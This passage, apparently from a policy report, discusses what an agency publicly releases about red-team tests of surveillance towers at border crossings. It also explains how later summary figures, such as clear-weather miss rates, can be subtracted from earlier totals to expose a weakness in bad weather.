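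The public report can give the date, the number of crossings, the testers' names, the kinds of attack and the overall miss and false-alarm rates with their margins of error. It should also state whether the tested version is still in use. The full results go to the agency, the inspector general and the legislators who oversee the agency.

Even summary figures can reveal more than the agency intended. Suppose it reports that a tower missed 20 of 200 crossings overall, and later publishes a result for clear weather of 5 misses in 150. Anyone can then subtract to find that the tower missed 15 of 50 crossings in bad weather, or 30%. Before each release, the agency should compare the new figures with everything already published and combine any groups that would expose a current weakness.
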